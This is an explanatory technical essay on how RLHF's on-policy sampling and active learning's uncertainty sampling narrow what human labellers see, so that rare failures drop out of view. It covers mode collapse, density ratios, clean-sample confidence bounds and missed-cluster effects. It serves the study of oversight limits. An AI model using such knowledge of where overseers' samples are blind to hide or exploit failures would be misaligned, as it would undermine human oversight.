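# How narrowing the sample distribution hides failures from human overseers

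## The training loop and what overseers see of it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers apply it mostly to language models, the systems behind chatbots, after those models have learned to write by predicting text. For any input, a language model assigns a probability to each possible output. Researchers call the model being trained, viewed as this set of probabilities, the policy. Training shifts the probabilities towards outputs that people like.

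The people who judge a model's outputs are often also the ones who discover its failures, because they come across false claims, harmful advice or broken code as they read. When the policy being trained generates those outputs, training changes what the judges read. A kind of failure can then disappear from their sample either because the policy now rarely produces it or because they no longer see the inputs and outputs that would reveal it.

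### One round of training

Each round begins with a prompt drawn from a collection. The current policy writes two answers, and a person reads both and picks the better one. Developers add this comparison to a dataset of earlier ones and use the dataset to train a reward model, which predicts, as a score, how much people would like an answer. They then update the policy so that its answers score higher, and the updated policy writes the answers in the next round. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop this way. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that production systems seldom run the process only once, since developers keep revising the preference data, the test prompts and the reward models.

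*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested an early version of the loop on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared clips one to two seconds long, spent three to five seconds on each pair, and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to language models at Anthropic, giving paid crowdworkers new policies about once a week. In controlled experiments, researchers often replace the people with a large reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) did this for four rounds, with comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each.

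Turning comparisons into scores takes a rule that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, points out that only score gaps between answers to the same prompt matter, since adding ten points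 to every answer to one prompt changes no prediction. So if both answers to a prompt share a fault to the same degree, comparing them doesn't show how bad the fault is.

An update that only raised the score would soon lead the policy to produce outputs unlike anything people had judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which preference training starts. This is called the KL penalty, after Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To compute it, developers take the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, then average over the outputs the policy produces. A weight, β, sets the strength of the penalty. This weight can be tiny. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without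 the penalty altogether.

The penalty does little to keep rare outputs visible to overseers, because it is averaged over only the outputs the policy still produces. If a class of answers made up 1% of the reference model's output, a policy that drops the whole class and keeps everything else in proportion has a divergence of about 0.01. In some of the runs by Wolf and colleagues, the divergence exceeded 200.

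### Fixed comparisons and fresh ones

In offline training, people compare a batch of answers once, often answers from the reference model, and developers train on that fixed log. In Kang's formal version of the offline case, the fitted reward model has no influence on the data. Online training collects new answers as it proceeds, and researchers call this on-policy sampling when the answers come from the current version of the policy. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods as drawing prompts from a distribution p and answers from a distribution μ. They differ only in μ, which is whatever a fixed dataset contains in offline training and the policy in online training.

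Usage is looser than this suggests. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) finds no agreed definition, and itself counts training as online whenever the policy gets live scores, even from a reward model that never changes. *BPO* (2024) reserves "on-policy" for training that consistently uses the learning policy's own samples, and calls a method online if it uses samples from any intermediate version. For oversight, the useful distinction is whether a person reads the policy's new answers. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyses a common two-stage procedure in which developers fit a reward model once, to a fixed set of comparisons, and then use it to score the policy's new answers. The policy changes throughout, but no step in this procedure has a person read those answers, whereas in the loop described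 above people read them every round.

That reading is worthwhile because a fixed log becomes outdated. As the policy moves away from the reference model, its answers stop resembling the ones the reward model learned from, and the scores become unreliable. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start, their system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the video game Pong but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Labels gathered later in training can correct errors of this kind.

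But a fixed log stays as broad as it was when people made it, while each new on-policy batch reflects what was approved in earlier batches. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes standard online sampling as passive, relying only on the policy's own randomness for variety. Training tends to reduce that randomness. Bai and colleagues noted in 2022 that RLHF lowers the policy's entropy (roughly, how spread out its outputs are), which limits the diversity of the data that people then label. They gave crowdworkers several snapshots of the policy at once, which they called a partial remedy.

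Old comparisons can stay in the training data. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by fitting the reward model to the data from every round, so it still learned from the broad early rounds. But the people reading the current answers do not see those rounds again, and the early answers came from a policy that no longer exists.

### Narrower inputs, narrower outputs

The symbols p and μ also mark two separate ways for a sample to narrow.

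Inputs narrow when some kinds of prompt are scarce or missing. In the Anthropic study, crowdworkers wrote their own prompts. Nobody had told them to test the models' programming, and most of them probably lacked the expertise, so the feedback data contained hardly any conversations about code. Whatever mistakes the models made in code were missing too, and more varied answers to the existing prompts would not have revealed them. This kind of gap comes from how people collect prompts and can occur even if the policy hasn't changed. In a long conversation, though, the policy's earlier answers are part of the next input, so narrower outputs can also narrow the inputs.

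Outputs narrow when the policy's answers to the same prompt become more similar. Suppose the reference model gets a drug dose wrong in one answer out of 50, and the trained policy does so in one out of 5,000. A labeller who compares two answers at a time would encounter the error in about 4% of pairs at first and 0.04% later. The failure really has become rarer on that prompt, but the labels don't show whether it would stay rare if a patient worded the question differently or if another month of training changed the probabilities again.

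### Coverage and the density ratio

The labelling distribution supplies the prompts and answers that people judge. The target distribution is the one overseers want to draw conclusions about, such as every conversation that users will have with the model next month. Coverage is how well the labelling distribution represents what the target distribution contains, and coverage loss is the drop in coverage when the labelling distribution narrows.

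The simplest measure of coverage is the density ratio. For a given prompt and answer, divide the target probability by the labelling probability. A ratio of 1 means that people see the case as often as it occurs in the target. At 100 they see it a hundred times too seldom. If the labelling probability is zero and the target probability is not, the ratio is infinite, and no number of labels will turn the case up. The probability of a prompt with its answer is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the answer given the prompt, so the ratio splits in two:

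density ratio = (target ÷ labelling probability of the prompt) × (target ÷ labelling probability of the answer, given the prompt).

A sample can be too narrow in its prompts and in its answers, and the two effects multiply. If a type of prompt is ten times rarer in the sample than in the target distribution, and the bad answer to that prompt is also ten times rarer, labellers see the failure a hundred times less often than they would under the target distribution.

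A single number for a whole dataset has to summarise many such ratios. Song and colleagues use the largest ratio, so one output can make the result very high. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the coverage profile, which is the share of the target's outputs for which the ratio is at least N. The paper contrasts this with KL divergence, the average of the logarithm of the ratio, which can be low even when the ratios in the tail, where rare failures occur, are very high. Neither the coverage profile nor KL divergence can be measured in general, because both depend on the target's probabilities, which are usually unknown. Developers of a deployed model have much the same problem, because they can calculate how probable an answer is under their policy but not how probable it is that users will ask a given question.

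Whether on-policy training improves coverage depends on the target distribution. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that it does so from round to round in a simplified setting with large enough batches. Their target is the ideal policy that training aims for, and it makes sense that a policy produces better samples of that ideal as it approaches it. An overseer looking for failures on unusual prompts has a different target, and the same updates can worsen coverage of it. On-policy sampling perfectly covers the current policy's behaviour on the current prompts, where every ratio of target to sampling probability is 1. Overseers can go wrong when they extend conclusions from those samples to other prompts, other settings or later versions of the policy.

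### What a clean sample rules out

Even with perfect coverage, a finite sample can miss failures. If a failure occurs in a fraction ε of outputs, a sample of n independent outputs contains no instance of it with probability (1 − ε)^n.

| Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 outputs show none | Chance that 100,000 outputs show none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.005% |
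| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 90% |

Overseers usually need to reason in the other direction, from a clean sample to the failure rates that could have produced it. Setting (1 − ε)^n, the chance of a clean sample, equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on ε. Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε for small ε, that limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication, for series of more than 30 patients. With 95% confidence, 1,000 clean outputs put the failure rate below about 0.3%, and 100,000 put it below about 0.003%. A service that gives ten million answers a day could still fail 30,000 times a day at the first limit and 300 times a day at the second.

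Standard statistical fitting assigns a probability of zero to any outcome that never appears in the sample, even if the outcome is possible. Chen and colleagues work through this problem for a rare outcome, which has a good chance of never appearing unless the sample is larger than one over its probability.

The 3/n rule also holds only for the distribution that supplied the sample. Even if overseers knew that no density ratio exceeded 100, they could only limit the failure rate on the target distribution to 100 × 3/n, which is 30% for 1,000 clean outputs and 0.3% for 100,000. They would need to label 100 times as many outputs to get the same limit as they would by sampling directly from the target distribution.

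The rule has other conditions, which medicine has studied for longer. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the rule to subgroups such as age bands, with n as the size of the subgroup. If only 50 of 1,000 clean outputs are in Portuguese, the upper limit on the failure rate in Portuguese is 6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles. The rule also assumes that failures are independent, which is harder to achieve in preference training than among patients in a ward. Two answers to one prompt will often fail together, and clean outputs from earlier rounds describe earlier policies, so the n that applies to today's policy may be much smaller than the dataset.

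A failure that disappears from the sample may have become rare where it matters, or it may only be unseen. Bai and colleagues met a small instance of this problem when they tried to measure gender bias by having models complete sentences such as "The CEO was a". Their RLHF models supplied a gendered word less than a tenth as often as models without that training, which left too little to measure. So the researchers rewrote the sentences to state the gender first and had the models supply the occupation. In that form, the biases of the RLHF models closely tracked those of the underlying language models.

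## How preference training concentrates outputs

For any fixed reward model, exactly one policy best balances a high score with a low KL penalty. We can use the formula for that policy to calculate how often human labelers would still see each kind of answer.

### The policy that training aims for

Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the reference model answers prompt x with y, let π(y|x) be the same probability under the policy, and let r(x,y) be the reward model's score. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

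average of r(x,y) − β × average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where both averages run over the policy's own answers. The best policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so papers often drop it and write π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

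To see why this policy is best, rearrange the formula into r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x) and substitute that for the score in the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest at π*.

Because of the factor π₀, an answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, and one that it gives often starts with an advantage. The factor exp(r/β) grows exponentially with the score r, and it grows faster when β is smaller. The formula doesn't correct errors in the scores, so an answer that the reward model overrates is raised by the same factor as a good answer with the same score.

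Suppose the reference model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt, with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0, and β is 0.5.

| Kind of answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 2 | 54.6 | 32.76 | 92.6% |
| Second | 0.35 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.59 | 7.3% |
| Third | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.14% |

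The products add up to Z = 35.4. In 10,000 labelled answers, the third kind would appear about 500 times under the reference model and about 14 times under the optimal policy. If those answers are bad, this reduction is the purpose of training. But a variety of bad answer that makes up 1% of the third kind would appear five times in 10,000 answers from the reference model and only about once in 70,000 from the optimal policy.

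The result depends heavily on β. With the same rewards, the third kind makes up 2.2% of answers at β = 2, 0.9% at β = 1, and about one in six billion at β = 0.1.

Researchers call this kind of concentration mode collapse, where a mode is a peak in a probability distribution. Whether the KL penalty prevents it depends on what counts as collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and proves that it gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does, which the paper presents as a guarantee against mode collapse. But the guarantee holds even when an answer's probability is one in six billion, which is so low that no labeller will ever see that answer.

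GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take the opposite view. They argue that the objective often specifies a policy with a single mode, so that an algorithm which optimises it perfectly will still collapse. They compare two answers to the same prompt, for which Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β].

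A fixed lead in reward therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output. At β = 0.001, the weight that Bai and colleagues used, a lead of 0.01 multiplies them by about 22,000. Real training stops after a limited number of updates and may never raise the odds that much, but it pushes them in that direction.

If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their odds are the same as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that equal rewards are common when a program marks answers right or wrong. Suppose the reference model gives one correct solution 20% of the time and another 0.2% of the time. The optimal policy will produce the first 100 times as often as the second at any β, so weakening the penalty doesn't change the ratio between them.

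### What the comparisons add

Where the rewards come from people's choices, the formula turns disagreement among people into near-certainty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share p of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, the fitted reward gap is log[p/(1 − p)]. Putting this gap into the ratio above gives

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β).

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and notes that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the labellers' odds to between the 10th and the 100th power. If 80% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives both equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives A 99.9999% of the time. Even a 55–45 split becomes roughly 88–12. The policy matches the labellers' proportions only at β = 1.

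The majority of labellers can be wrong. If four in five prefer a confident explanation and the fifth recognises a mistake in it, the reward model records a 4-to-1 preference, which training turns into about a million to one. The correct explanation then stops appearing in later comparisons, so the labellers have no chance to reconsider. The same amplification helps if the minority votes are errors. Slocum and colleagues mention that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the Anthropic comparisons and that much of this was probably noise, in which case overweighting the majority works like taking a majority vote. The reward model cannot distinguish the two cases from the proportions alone.

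Labellers may also share a taste for ordinary text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people find familiar, predictable writing easier to process and so rate it higher. They represent this by splitting the reward into real usefulness and a bonus for typicality:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π₀(y|x) + noise.

To test whether raters prefer predictable text, researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset in which raters had given both answers the same mark for correctness. They measured predictability with base models, which are trained only to predict text. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The strength of this preference, α, was estimated at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. Some of this effect may be a preference for better writing, since two equally correct answers can still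 differ in clarity.

With the bonus included, the optimal policy becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which sharpens the distribution even among equally good answers. Suppose three such answers have reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. These stay the same when α = 0, which makes γ = 1, but become 78%, 17% and 5% when γ = 3. The values of α from HelpSteer can't be used directly in this formula, because they apply to the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. They are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

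AI judges, which increasingly stand in for human labellers, also favour predictable writing, but this preference does not seem to grow as a model's outputs narrow. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training (all training after the initial text prediction) makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favours predictable writing when judging.

### Why common answers gain most

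So far we have assumed that the reward model scores every answer. In practice, training scores only the answers that the policy produces, which favours the common ones. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple case in which an answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and appeared in a sample from the base model, and 0 otherwise.

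Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise, with β = 0.5. If the sample includes both correct answers, the optimal policy roughly doubles their probabilities, to 80% and 4%. The common answer gains 40 percentage points and the rare one gains two, which Gai and colleagues call reinforcement bias. But a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing the rare answer. In that case the answer gets no reward, and the optimal policy cuts its probability from 2% to about 0.6% even though it is correct, an effect known as selection bias. Among wrong answers, the common ones lose the most probability, so training most reduces the errors that labellers already see most often.

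Training on some prompts can make correct answers to others less likely. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in language models trained on about 40,000 automatically marked mathematics problems. On four separate tests, accuracy on a single attempt rose steadily, but the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below the base model's level after about 300 training steps and kept falling. The models learned from their own sampled answers, so problems they already solved often supplied most of the learning signal, while those they almost never solved supplied next to none. Nguyen and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not prevent this.

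Without a KL penalty, the pull towards common answers has no natural stopping point. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) studies training that maximises only the average reward. Each outcome's push on the policy is its current probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). The log-odds between two outcomes change at a rate equal to the difference between their pushes.

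A model might give two equally good answers with probabilities of 60% and 30%, each earning a reward of 1, and a bad answer with a probability of 10% and a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.9, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.1. Training pushes each answer up by its probability times its advantage, which is 0.06 for the first and 0.03 for the second. The more common answer therefore pulls further ahead, although it is no better. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is unavoidable under this objective. The collapse requires at least one worse outcome, because if all rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero. In their test on a grid with four equally good regions, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region despite a bonus for randomness. They say a KL penalty works against the collapse but needs careful tuning.

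The last cause is the limit on what a neural network can represent. A developer who wants only valid outputs might hope that training removes the invalid ones and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest as they were in the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a qualitative prediction for the case where no setting of the network's parameters produces that distribution. With a small β, training moves towards policies that the network can represent and that are almost always valid, and the easiest of these repeat a handful of safe outputs. The paper gives no figure for how small β has to be.

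### Diversity before and after post-training

The derivations give the direction of the effect, but measuring its size requires sampling from real models. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic attempt in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared RLHF, using a KL weight of 0.05, to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers and usually comes before preference training. Using versions of LLaMA 7B, a small model by current standards, they drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and scored each set of 16 for variety in wording, meaning and logical content.

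Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to a single prompt and, on some measures, also made answers to different prompts more alike. However, the RLHF models did better than the SFT models on unfamiliar kinds of input. Later citations often make the loss of variety sound more general than it was. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, point out that Kirk and colleagues saw the loss in summarisation but found no meaningful difference in instruction following.

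Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied a model's answers were at each stage of training. They used 13 saved versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released its training data and intermediate stages. On 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers per prompt and compared their meanings. One line of models, Think, learned to reason step by step by imitating two other AI models. Another, Instruct, continued from Think's supervised fine-tuning stage with examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatic marking. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

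| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

*Changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity in meaning, averaged over the 15 tasks.*

In both of the full pipelines, the largest loss of variety came before preference training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) offers a reason. In a simplified model of training, imitation that covers only some kinds of output drives the probability of the rest to zero at the optimum. Two teachers with similar habits would leave many kinds uncovered. Preference training then starts from the narrowed model, and if developers also use that model as the reference, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to it. DPO still mattered where variety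 remained. In Instruct, it removed 23 of the 62 points left after SFT.

The RL-Zero result appears to conflict with the claim that collapse is inevitable, because the models were trained without a KL penalty and kept 93% of the base model's diversity. But they had also learned much less than Think. On a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models got 50–61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The theory describes where training ends up if it continues, and these models may not have changed much from the base model yet.

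A model's outputs can become less diverse just because it makes fewer mistakes. To separate this effect from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was narrowing among acceptable answers. The share was 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming test, and less than 10% on another, where nearly all the lost diversity had consisted of wrong answers.

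### Evidence that variety can survive

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety is of little use unless the outputs are good. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, sampled 32 programs per task, and ran them. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical results on all the inputs, even if their code differed.

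By this measure, models with preference training produced more variety than base models or models with SFT alone. Their code was more uniform, and their valid programs contained more duplicates than those from SFT models, but so many more programs worked that the total number of distinct, working programs went up. The same overall pattern appeared across 100 creative writing prompts, using an AI judge. Preference training can therefore give a user who wants 20 usable ideas more to choose from.

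Models can also be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided this by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the human population, and a ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than people. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models they tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they scored how similar two solutions were, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the ratios close to 1 on the surveys and moved them towards 1 on the programming problems, from both above and below.

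This is compatible with the Olmo results, though the two may seem to conflict. Skobelev and colleagues trained on answers from the population they wanted to match, while Think was trained to imitate two AI models. The breadth of the examples seems to have mattered a great deal in both cases. Neither result rules out the effect of preference training, which aims for approved answers and has no human distribution to match.

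### Rare or gone

A model may still be able to produce an output that has disappeared from its samples. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability, and in creative writing this recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity with no new training. A model asked to name a US state kept returning states like California and Texas, but when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution over states, it gave one close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. In image models, *ReNFT* (2026) describes collapse as a compression of probability and reports that kinds of images that had nearly vanished came back after further training.

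Karouzos and colleagues tried to bring variety back by stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered, but the answers stayed just as uniform and accuracy fell on the harder tasks. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and can't be fixed only by changing how the model is used. But turning off reasoning is very different from asking for a list, so its failure doesn't predict that asking for a list will also fail.

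Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one favouring individual choice and one favouring the group. The models soon gave that side's answer by default, even on topics absent from the training. As training went on, they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when the prompt explicitly asked for it. This decline was greater when the penalty for diverging from the base model was weaker. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. A little extra training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged.

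Asking a model directly is therefore a weak test for failures. A model that doesn't produce a certain kind of answer when asked may be unable to do so only for now, and a modest amount of further training can restore that ability.

### What diversity scores leave out

None of these scores was designed to find failures, and rare outputs hardly affect them. The matching rate that Skobelev and colleagues use is the sum of the squared probabilities of all answers. A harmful answer with a probability of one in a thousand adds only one millionth to that sum, so the score would not noticeably change if that answer disappeared. A set of 16 answers would rarely contain it anyway.

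Some definitions of diversity deliberately ignore differences between failures. In the programming study by Shypula and colleagues, two programs that both fail count as identical, even if one crashes immediately and the other returns nothing for a single unusual input. This makes sense for measuring useful variety, but a model could lose ten ways of failing, or acquire ten new ones, without changing the measured variety of its failures.

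Whether diversity rises or falls can depend on how it is measured. On creative writing prompts, Think's score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone reading a few of those stories would notice the varied vocabulary and could easily miss that the plots had become more alike.

A diversity score doesn't show which outputs went missing. In the three-answer example, the chance that two answers are of the same kind rises from 49% to 86% whether the third kind is dangerous medical advice or a correct diagnosis that most labellers didn't recognise. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge this limit for contested questions, where they can detect that answers have narrowed but not which perspectives are missing. Their split between right and wrong answers goes further than most, but it groups all wrong answers together. On the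 programming test where over 90% of the lost variety came from removing errors, the figures don't show whether those errors were harmless slips or the only visible examples of a fault that still occurs on other prompts.

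## How active learning can overlook whole groups of cases

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people label. As in online preference training, the labels people have already given affect what they label next. This feedback loop is easier to study in active learning because the set of examples is fixed, and researchers who know all the true labels can count exactly what the algorithm missed.

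### Uncertainty sampling

Active learning usually trains a classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes such as relevant and irrelevant. It starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples, and people label a few of them at random. A widely used strategy called uncertainty sampling then repeats three steps:

1. Fit a classifier to all the labels collected so far.
2. Find the unlabelled example closest to the classifier's boundary, where it rates the two classes as about equally likely.
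3. Have a person label that example, then go back to step 1.

Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta considers examples on a line, where those to the left of some unknown point are negative and those to the right are positive. Labelling an example near the middle of the stretch where the point could lie roughly halves that stretch. If random labelling needs a million labels to find the point accurately enough, active learning needs about 20.

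*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives a small example in which the same method goes permanently wrong. The data again lie on a line, but now in four groups, here called A, B, C and D from left to right. The classifier is a threshold that labels everything to its left negative and everything to its right positive.

| Group | Share of data | True labels | Errors with threshold in the middle of C | Errors with threshold between A and B |
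|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | negative | none | none |
| B | 5% | positive | all of B | none |
| C | 5% | left half negative, right half positive | none | left half of C |
| D | 45% | positive | none | none |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

Ten random starting examples have a 35% chance of coming only from A and D. If they do, any threshold between those two groups fits the labels, and one near the middle falls in C. The unlabelled example nearest the threshold is also in C, so a person labels that one. The threshold shifts slightly, and the next query is in C again. The threshold settles in the middle of C, with an error of 5%, and no one labels an example from B.

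Buying more labels does not help, even if the supply is infinite. In a finite pool, the learner would eventually run out of examples in C and move on, but C holds 50,000 examples in a pool of a million. Random labelling would have corrected the mistake much sooner. A random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 examples from B and 25 from the negative half of C, so the better threshold would make about half as many errors on that sample.

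The labels the learner collects also hide the mistake. The threshold in the middle of C classifies all of them correctly, while the better threshold gets about half of the queries in C wrong. Anyone comparing the two thresholds on the collected labels would pick the worse one, and each new batch of labels would make that choice look safer.

### Missed clusters and missed classes in text

Similar gaps appear in real documents, which are messier than points on a line. *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, by Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, reported that about a third of the relevant documents in a Reuters news collection were in clusters that the learner had missed after 100 rounds. The paper, a follow-up to their *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (2006), calls this the missed cluster effect.

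They trained classifiers for 43 Reuters categories, each starting from five relevant and five irrelevant documents, and ran uncertainty sampling for 200 rounds. They measured precision, the share of accepted documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the classifier accepts. For GVIO, the code for stories about war, precision was 83% but recall only 54%. A classifier trained on all the labels reached a recall of 77%, so choosing labels by uncertainty had lowered recall by 23 percentage points. In one industry category, precision was 100% and recall 6%, so someone who checked only the accepted documents would have found no errors. Some categories were so rare that the learner had only about 15 relevant examples, so missed clusters may not explain all of the lost recall.

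After 50 rounds, Velipasaoglu and colleagues tried to recover the missing documents by restricting the search to documents that contained at least one of ten characteristic words, drawn from the documents already labelled. For GVIO, relevant documents were about 15 times as common in this subset as in the whole unlabelled pool, and the current classifier was rejecting most of them. Recall for GVIO rose by 28%, to about 69%. The average gain across all categories was only 5%, and the rarest categories did not improve, probably because the learner had too few relevant examples to identify useful words.

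Schütze and colleagues also found that the bias in an actively collected training set makes it hard to tell whether a classifier has learned a category. They gave evidence that no general and efficient method solves this problem.

Sometimes the learner overlooks an entire class. Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, studied this missed class effect in named-entity recognition, which finds names in text and sorts them by type. They mixed news and biomedical sentences into a corpus where words naming cancers outnumbered words naming people by 9.4 to 1, and no sentence contained both. They started the learner with 20 sentences that contained neither. They measured uncertainty by the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, where a smaller margin means greater uncertainty.

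When the learner selected single words, it overlooked people's names until it had collected more than 4,000 labels. When it selected whole sentences, it overlooked them for almost 30,000 words. If labelling had stopped before then, the classifier would have found cancers reasonably well but no people at all. It had been confidently wrong about people's names from the start, with large margins on them. The learner found the class by accident, when the classifier mistook a few names for doubtful cancer terms and they were labelled correctly. That correction lowered the classifier's confidence about other names, so learning sped up.

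Tomanek and colleagues found that a learner is more likely to come across an overlooked class by accident when different classes appear together. In a real biomedical corpus, 26% of the sentences that mentioned the more common class also mentioned the rarer one. A learner that selected whole sentences therefore picked up examples of the rare class along the way and had little trouble finding it, even when its starting sentences contained none. A learner that selected single words from the same corpus still took longer to find the class.

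### Keeping every classifier that still fits

In the four-group example, the starting labels are consistent with many thresholds, which differ in how they classify every example in B. Uncertainty sampling keeps only one of these thresholds. That threshold is far from B, so the learner treats its predictions on B as certain, although no label supports that certainty.

The CAL algorithm, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, instead keeps track of the version space, the set of all classifiers that fit the labels so far. Examples arrive one at a time. If every classifier in the version space gives an example the same label, CAL accepts that label; otherwise, it sends the example to a person to label. The first example from B would therefore go to a person.

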